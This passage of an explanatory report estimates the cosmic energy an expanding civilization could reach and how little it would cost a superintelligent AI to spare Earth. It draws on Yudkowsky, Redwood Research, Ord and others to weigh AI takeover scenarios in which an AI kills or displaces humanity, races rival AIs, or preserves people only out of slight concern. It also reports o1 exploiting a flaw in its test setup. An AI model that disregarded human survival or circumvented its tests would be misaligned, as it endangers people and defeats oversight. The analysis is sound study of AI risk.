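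The *Doomsday Argument* also challenges large estimates of any kind. It assumes that we are unlikely to be among the very first people who will ever live. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If our place in the order of births is typical, the chance that the final total exceeds 10^16 is about 1 in 100,000.

Newberry replies that the same reasoning gives an infinite expected number of people, because the probability of a larger total falls too slowly for the average to be finite. That reply fails if physics limits the number of people. With a limit of 10^58 lives, the expected total would be only about 10^13, or a little over 100 times the number of people born so far. Newberry's other replies are stronger. The argument supplies only a starting probability, which other evidence can change. The self-indication assumption, which favours theories with more observers, also exactly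 cancels the argument's effect.

### An error budget

The gap between sunlight and starlight is 30.5 orders of magnitude if a civilization reaches the whole affectable universe, meets no rivals and collects only starlight. The table shows how much other assumptions would change it.

| Source of doubt | Range considered | Change in the gap, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the craft | 80% of light speed | −0.3 |
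| | 50% of light speed | −0.9 |
| | 10% of light speed | −3.0 |
| Rival civilizations | None to very common | 0 to −5 |
| Dark energy (constant w) | w from −1.1 to −0.8 | −0.2 to +0.5 |
| Usable matter and how it yields energy | Starlight to the best possible accretion | 0 to +3.9 |
| Earth's habitable future | 9.2 billion to 0.5 billion years | −0.7 to +0.6 |

The losses from limited speed and from rivals overlap, so adding both in full would count part of the loss twice. In Olson's example of an unsuccessful search for rivals, each civilization gets about 100 million galaxies whether expansion is at 50% or 90% of light speed, a loss of 2.2 orders of magnitude. In the comments on *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment*, one reader suggests accounting for aliens with "divide by 1000 or something". That would be a loss of three orders of magnitude, which is well within the range of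 published estimates.

The table omits the length of the stelliferous era because it hardly matters here. It was the largest uncertainty when comparing lengths of time, but the stars' fuel limits the total energy they can release, no matter how slowly they burn.

If every assumption pushed the gap in the same direction, it could be as small as about 25 orders or as large as about 35. In practice, some errors would probably cancel out. As an illustration, suppose the typical errors are 0.5 orders for speed, 1 for rivals, 0.3 for dark energy, 1.5 for usable matter and 0.3 for Earth's future. If they are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares:

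√(0.5² + 1² + 0.3² + 1.5² + 0.3²) ≈ 1.9 orders

Usable matter contributes the most to this, and rivals come next. Whether plants die in one billion years or two has very little effect.

The table leaves out two possibilities. If dark energy is fading, the reachable volume could grow by three orders of magnitude over about two trillion years, and then keep growing. An AI could also keep Earth going with resources from elsewhere. Running Harry's artificial sun on fuel from the giant planets would eventually give Earth 4.9 × 10^40 J, which would narrow the gap by 6.7 orders. But the AI would be supplying that energy from outside Earth, which is a more generous arrangement than a terrestrial reservation.

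### Where the expansion stops

The largest uncertainty by far is whether a civilization can travel between stars, or between galaxies. If it never leaves the solar system, it has only the Sun, which will keep shining for billions of years after Earth's plants have died. The gap in total energy is then about 10 orders of magnitude. If it fills the Milky Way but goes no further, the gap is about 21.5 orders of magnitude.

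Suppose there is a 20% chance that expansion stops at the solar system, a 20% chance that it stops at the galaxy, and a 60% chance that it continues to other galaxies. These probabilities are only illustrative.

| Where expansion stops | Probability | Energy, compared with Earth's | Contribution to the expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar system | 20% | 10^10 | 2 × 10^9 |
| Milky Way | 20% | 3 × 10^21 | 6 × 10^20 |
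| Affectable universe | 60% | 3 × 10^30 | 1.8 × 10^30 |

The average gap is 24.6 orders of magnitude. The *standard deviation*, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is 8.1, about four times the combined error from all the other uncertainties. Raising the chance of intergalactic travel to 85%, with a 10% chance of staying within the galaxy and a 5% chance of staying within the solar system, still leaves a standard deviation of 5.

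The expected amount of energy is far less sensitive to the probabilities. With those in the table, it is 1.8 × 10^30 times Earth's total, only 0.2 orders of magnitude below the figure if intergalactic travel were certain. The other two cases together contribute less than a billionth of it. Even if the chance of reaching other galaxies were one in a million, that case would still contribute about a thousand times as much as the Milky Way case. The two contributions would be equal only if that chance were around one in a billion.

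Greaves and MacAskill make the same point about lives. A 50% chance of extinction only halves the expected number of future people, whereas a small chance of a much larger population can multiply it many times over. In their example, if the baseline is ten billion lives per century for a million years, a 1% chance of a trillion per century for 100 million years raises the expected number a hundredfold. The largest scenario with any real chance of happening therefore accounts for most of the expected number.

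Could someone be so sceptical that the largest scenario dropped out? Newberry imagines a reader who rules out settling the Milky Way or other galaxies and gives the solar system a chance of only 1 in 10,000. That reader should still expect about 10^23 lives, nearly all of them beyond Earth. (Newberry prints 10^28, but the stated inputs do not lead to that number.)

Ruling out distant galaxies entirely is hard to justify. Bostrom points out that when an analysis finds a tiny probability, the chance of a hidden flaw in the analysis may be much larger than that probability. The Milky Way would matter as much as the galaxies beyond it only if the argument that intergalactic travel is impossible had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong. The objections about dust, radiation and travel times are serious but nowhere near that certain.

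Letting a very unlikely case decide the answer is still uncomfortable, and Greaves and MacAskill share this concern. Their main estimate is that we should expect at least 10^24 future people, but they also test their conclusions with 10^18, which corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance of filling the solar system, and with 10^14, which assumes that nobody ever settles space. The concern is much less pressing if the chance of intergalactic travel is 10% or 60%.

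Averaging Earth's share instead of the total energy gives a very different answer. Earth's share is largest when expansion stops at the solar system, so that case dominates the average. With the probabilities in the table, the average share is 20% of 10^-10, or about 2 × 10^-11, a gap of only 10.7 orders of magnitude. Yet there is only a 20% chance that Earth's share would be anywhere near that large. The expected total is the right figure for estimating how much energy humanity might give up by staying on Earth. For Earth's likely share, the median is more useful because it is as likely to be too high as too low. In this example, the affectable-universe case has a 60% chance, so the median gap is about 30 orders of magnitude.

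## What leaving Earth alone would cost an expanding civilization

An AI that spared Earth would give up roughly Earth's share of the available resources, which is tiny. If the AI captured all the Sun's light, the sunlight that reaches Earth would be less than a billionth of its energy supply. If it spread between galaxies, that share would be far smaller. Sparing Earth would set the AI back most at the very beginning, when nearly all the mines, factories and power plants would be on Earth and doing without them could delay the expansion.

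### A small price is not a reason to pay

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) disputes the claim that superintelligences would ignore Earth because the solar system is so large. Earth receives 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output, the same fraction that $77 is of $170 billion, roughly the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault. Arnault could easily send a stranger $77, but being rich gives him no reason to. Likewise, an AI would leave a gap in its Dyson swarm only if it valued something on Earth that needs sunlight.

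Critics point out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, over a million times the sum in question. Yudkowsky disputes only that Arnault would spend money on a goal he doesn't share. Another objection is that people on Earth would be asking to keep something they already have. One reader compares them to someone who founded a company that earned $77 a year, lost it in a hostile takeover, and asks the new owner, who is now enormously rich, for a $77 pension. That request is more sympathetic, but it would still persuade only an owner who cared about fairness or about the founder.

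People might instead trade for their sunlight, but they would have to produce more of what the AI wanted than the AI could produce with the same sunlight. Those who think trade would work often appeal to *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries that make hot dogs and buns cut their combined labour from 76 hours to 70 by trading. But the principle doesn't guarantee that the weaker party's work is worth the resources it lives on. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but the work many of them did was no longer worth the cost of their hay.

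Trading with people might still use fewer resources than conquering them if they could inflict heavy losses. That seems possible against an early AI, but much less so against one that already controls the solar system.

Yudkowsky also assumes that at least one superintelligence would want nearly all the Sun's light. He expects companies to keep building AIs that work tenaciously, because those are the most profitable. Even an AI with modest aims might build a more ambitious successor to achieve them. His example of tenacity is o1, an OpenAI model told to break into a program during a security test. The program had failed to start, so o1 exploited a flaw in the test setup to start it and obtain the answer. But o1 was persisting at an assigned task, which is only weak evidence that a future AI would want unlimited energy.

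### How big the gap would have to be

The figure of 4.5 × 10^-10 is a minimum, and leaving a simple gap in the collectors would give up much more of the Sun's output. If the collectors orbited at Mercury's distance from the Sun, a gap that gave Earth its full sunlight would need a radius of about 430,000 km, so that it looked as large from Earth as the Sun does. It would let through 1.4 × 10^-5 of the Sun's output, and nearly all of that would miss Earth. The equivalent share of Arnault's fortune would rise from $77 to about $2.3 million.

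An AI could recover almost all of the lost light with a second layer of collectors further out. Alternatively, it could build the whole swarm beyond Earth's orbit, which would remove the need for a gap but require at least six times the collecting area.

An expanding civilization would give up far less by keeping people alive in a shelter than by leaving them the planet. By Yudkowsky's figures, eight billion human bodies use about 800 billion watts, less than 1/200,000 of the sunlight that Earth intercepts, though growing food and maintaining the shelter would add to that.

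### Would slight concern be enough?

According to Redwood Research, keeping people physically alive would set the AI back mainly by delaying its industrial expansion, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. The delay would reduce the resources the AI could eventually use by well under a billionth.

An AI might accept that loss because its training had left it with some regard for people. It might also expect a reward, for example from aliens it met later who wanted humanity to survive. Some people extend this to *acausal trade*, in which parties that can never communicate cooperate by predicting each other's choices. Redwood Research puts the chance that an AI would have at least a slight motivation of this kind at about 85%, and the chance that such a motivation would not be enough at 20%. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that the motivation exists and is enough.

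One critic of Yudkowsky's position compares this with human behaviour. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend far more on many causes, such as protecting wildlife or respecting gods that few people believe in. The critic thinks we know too little about how AIs form preferences to be confident that they would not care even this much.

People disagree partly because they are answering different questions. *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay by Yudkowsky's MIRI colleague Nate Soares, explains why an AI truly indifferent to humanity would destroy it, but leaves open how likely such indifference is.

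Yudkowsky and Soares take up that question in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that people care slightly about all sorts of strange things, and that AIs will encounter during training the idea of free people getting what they want. But they doubt that AIs will adopt a preference merely because they have encountered it, and they argue that caring about people in the right way is "a narrow target".

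In the podcast interview *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, Yudkowsky agrees that an AI would need to care about us only a tiny amount to spare us. But he thinks creating that tiny amount of care would be as hard as creating an AI that cared completely, just as someone would have to write all of Windows 11 even for a computer that ran it only occasionally. This comparison works if any useful concern for people has to be designed precisely, but it is weaker if AIs trained on human writing tend to pick up a rough version of that concern.

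An AI that cared about a distorted idea of humanity might replace people with simple simulations that always praised it. The prospect of trade may not protect Earth either. One commenter on Redwood Research's post argues that some future buyers might prefer stored copies of human minds to a living population, so an AI could keep the copies and still take Earth.

In a later exchange in those comments, the post's author gave a 35% chance that AIs would care enough in their own right to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. They gave a 75% chance that trade would provide enough incentive, provided the AIs cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. They also put the chance that rapid industrial expansion would kill most people at 35%, up from about 25%.

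### Why sparing Earth costs most at the start

Before any large-scale industry exists in space, Earth has almost all the industry and easy-to-reach matter that an AI could use. Suppose the AI's power supply starts out equal to the sunlight Earth intercepts, then doubles repeatedly as the AI builds collectors in space.

| Doublings | Total power | Earth's sunlight as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
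| 0 | 1.7 × 10^17 W | 100% |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10^17 W | 50% |
| 10 | 1.8 × 10^20 W | 0.1% |
| 20 | 1.8 × 10^23 W | one part in a million |
| 31 | 3.7 × 10^26 W | about one part in 2.2 billion |

Thirty-one doublings would take less than three years if each took a month, and 31 years if each took a year. At the 1.3% annual growth in energy demand that the IEA reported for 2025, they would take about 1,700 years.

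Growth on Earth would threaten its inhabitants long before the swarm was finished. About nine doublings of today's energy use would bring waste heat to 8% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, which is Balbi and Lingam's first danger threshold. To preserve the biosphere, an AI would have to move its growth into space by then, even if building on Earth were still faster.

An expanding civilization could leave Earth alone by sending a small *seed factory* to Mercury or the asteroids and expanding from there. A seed a millionth the size of Earth's industry would need 20 doublings to match it. That would take 20 months if each doubling took a month, or 20 years if each took a year. A seed ten times larger would save a little over three doublings.

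Competition could make even a short delay very harmful to the AI that delays. If two AIs were doubling their industry every month and one paused for a month to protect Earth, its industry would end up half the size of its rival's. It could then lose a war, and with it everything beyond Earth, even though civilization as a whole would lose almost nothing. Redwood Research lists an uncoordinated race between AIs among the reasons why an AI's slight concern for humans might not protect them. Some others think this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover.

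### What a delay costs

For a civilization with no rivals, the cost of delay depends on how fast the affectable universe shrinks. Its comoving radius is 16.5 billion light-years and shrinks by about one light-year a year. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the fraction of the volume lost each year is:

3 / (16.5 × 10^9) ≈ 1.8 × 10^-10

This is about one part in 5 billion, or three galaxies a year. Ord gives the losses from longer delays.

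| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | about 99.9999997% |

The percentages are nearly the same for any speed above about 2% of the speed of light. A civilization that relied on starlight would lose slightly more, because each year the stars also emit about one part in 29 billion of their remaining light.

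Ord sees little reason to hurry, because a year's delay would be worthwhile if it led to an increase of one part in 5 billion in the chance of success, the speed of the craft or the quality of what the civilization achieved.

Ord's rate can also express the value of Earth's sunlight as a length of delay. The calculation is this report's own:

1. Earth's share of the affectable universe's remaining starlight is about 3.3 × 10^-31.
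2. A loss of 1.8 × 10^-10 a year is 5.8 × 10^-18 a second.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 6 × 10^-14 seconds.

An intergalactic civilization that gave up Earth's sunlight would therefore lose as much as if it had set out less than a trillionth of a second late, a delay in which light travels about a fiftieth of a millimetre. Comparing power at a single moment instead of total energy gives a delay of 9 × 10^-13 seconds, which is still under a trillionth. Giving up Earth's ordinary matter would be equivalent to a delay of about 0.15 billionths of a second.

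These figures don't include the delay to the launches. If launching the probes took six hours of the Sun's output, losing Earth's share of the light would make it take about 10 microseconds longer. That delay would reduce the endowment by far more than the loss of the sunlight itself, but still by only about 6 × 10^-23 of the total.

A civilization that started expanding a year late would lose about 2 × 10^-10 of the resources it could reach, over 500 billion billion times as much as it would lose by leaving Earth its sunlight. An intergalactic AI deciding whether to spare Earth would therefore have to consider how much the decision would delay it, but could practically ignore the lost sunlight.

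The two losses are much closer in size for a civilization that never leaves the solar system. The sunlight Earth will receive over the next 1.8 billion years equals about ten months of the Sun's full output. By giving it up, such a civilization would lose roughly as much energy as it would by completing its Dyson swarm ten months late.

### How much delay an AI would accept

At Ord's rate, an AI willing to give up a fixed fraction of the endowment for Earth could afford the following delays.

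| Share of the endowment given up | Delay it would cover |
|---|---|
| One trillionth | 2 days |
| One ten-billionth | 7 months |
| One billionth | 5.5 years |
| One millionth | 5,500 years |

A billionth would easily cover the delay of up to a year that Redwood Research expects, but a trillionth would not cover even a month. Neither would cover 20 years of waiting for a seed factory to catch up. Whether "slight concern" would be enough therefore depends on how slight it was and how fast industry could grow in space.

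If an AI valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait, it would lose about 0.08% of the total value from a month's delay, more than 50 million times the loss at Ord's rate. But it would also care very little about galaxies that take billions of years to reach, so it would have less reason to seek them.

The table also assumes that an AI that cared about humans would devote a fixed fraction of its resources to them. A commenter on Redwood Research's post calls this a fallacy. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. An AI that slightly preferred a world with humans might still take the extra galaxies every time, because each galaxy would be worth more to it than Earth.

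The post argues in reply that some kinds of concern are not about getting as much as possible of something. Even people who try to maximize the total good would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, and they might leave aliens alone if that meant giving up almost nothing. An AI might similarly respect the wishes of people who already exist, but only if that respect were part of its motives. If it cared only about how much it had of whatever it wanted, it would value the three galaxies lost in a year's delay just as much whether it had 20 billion others or none.
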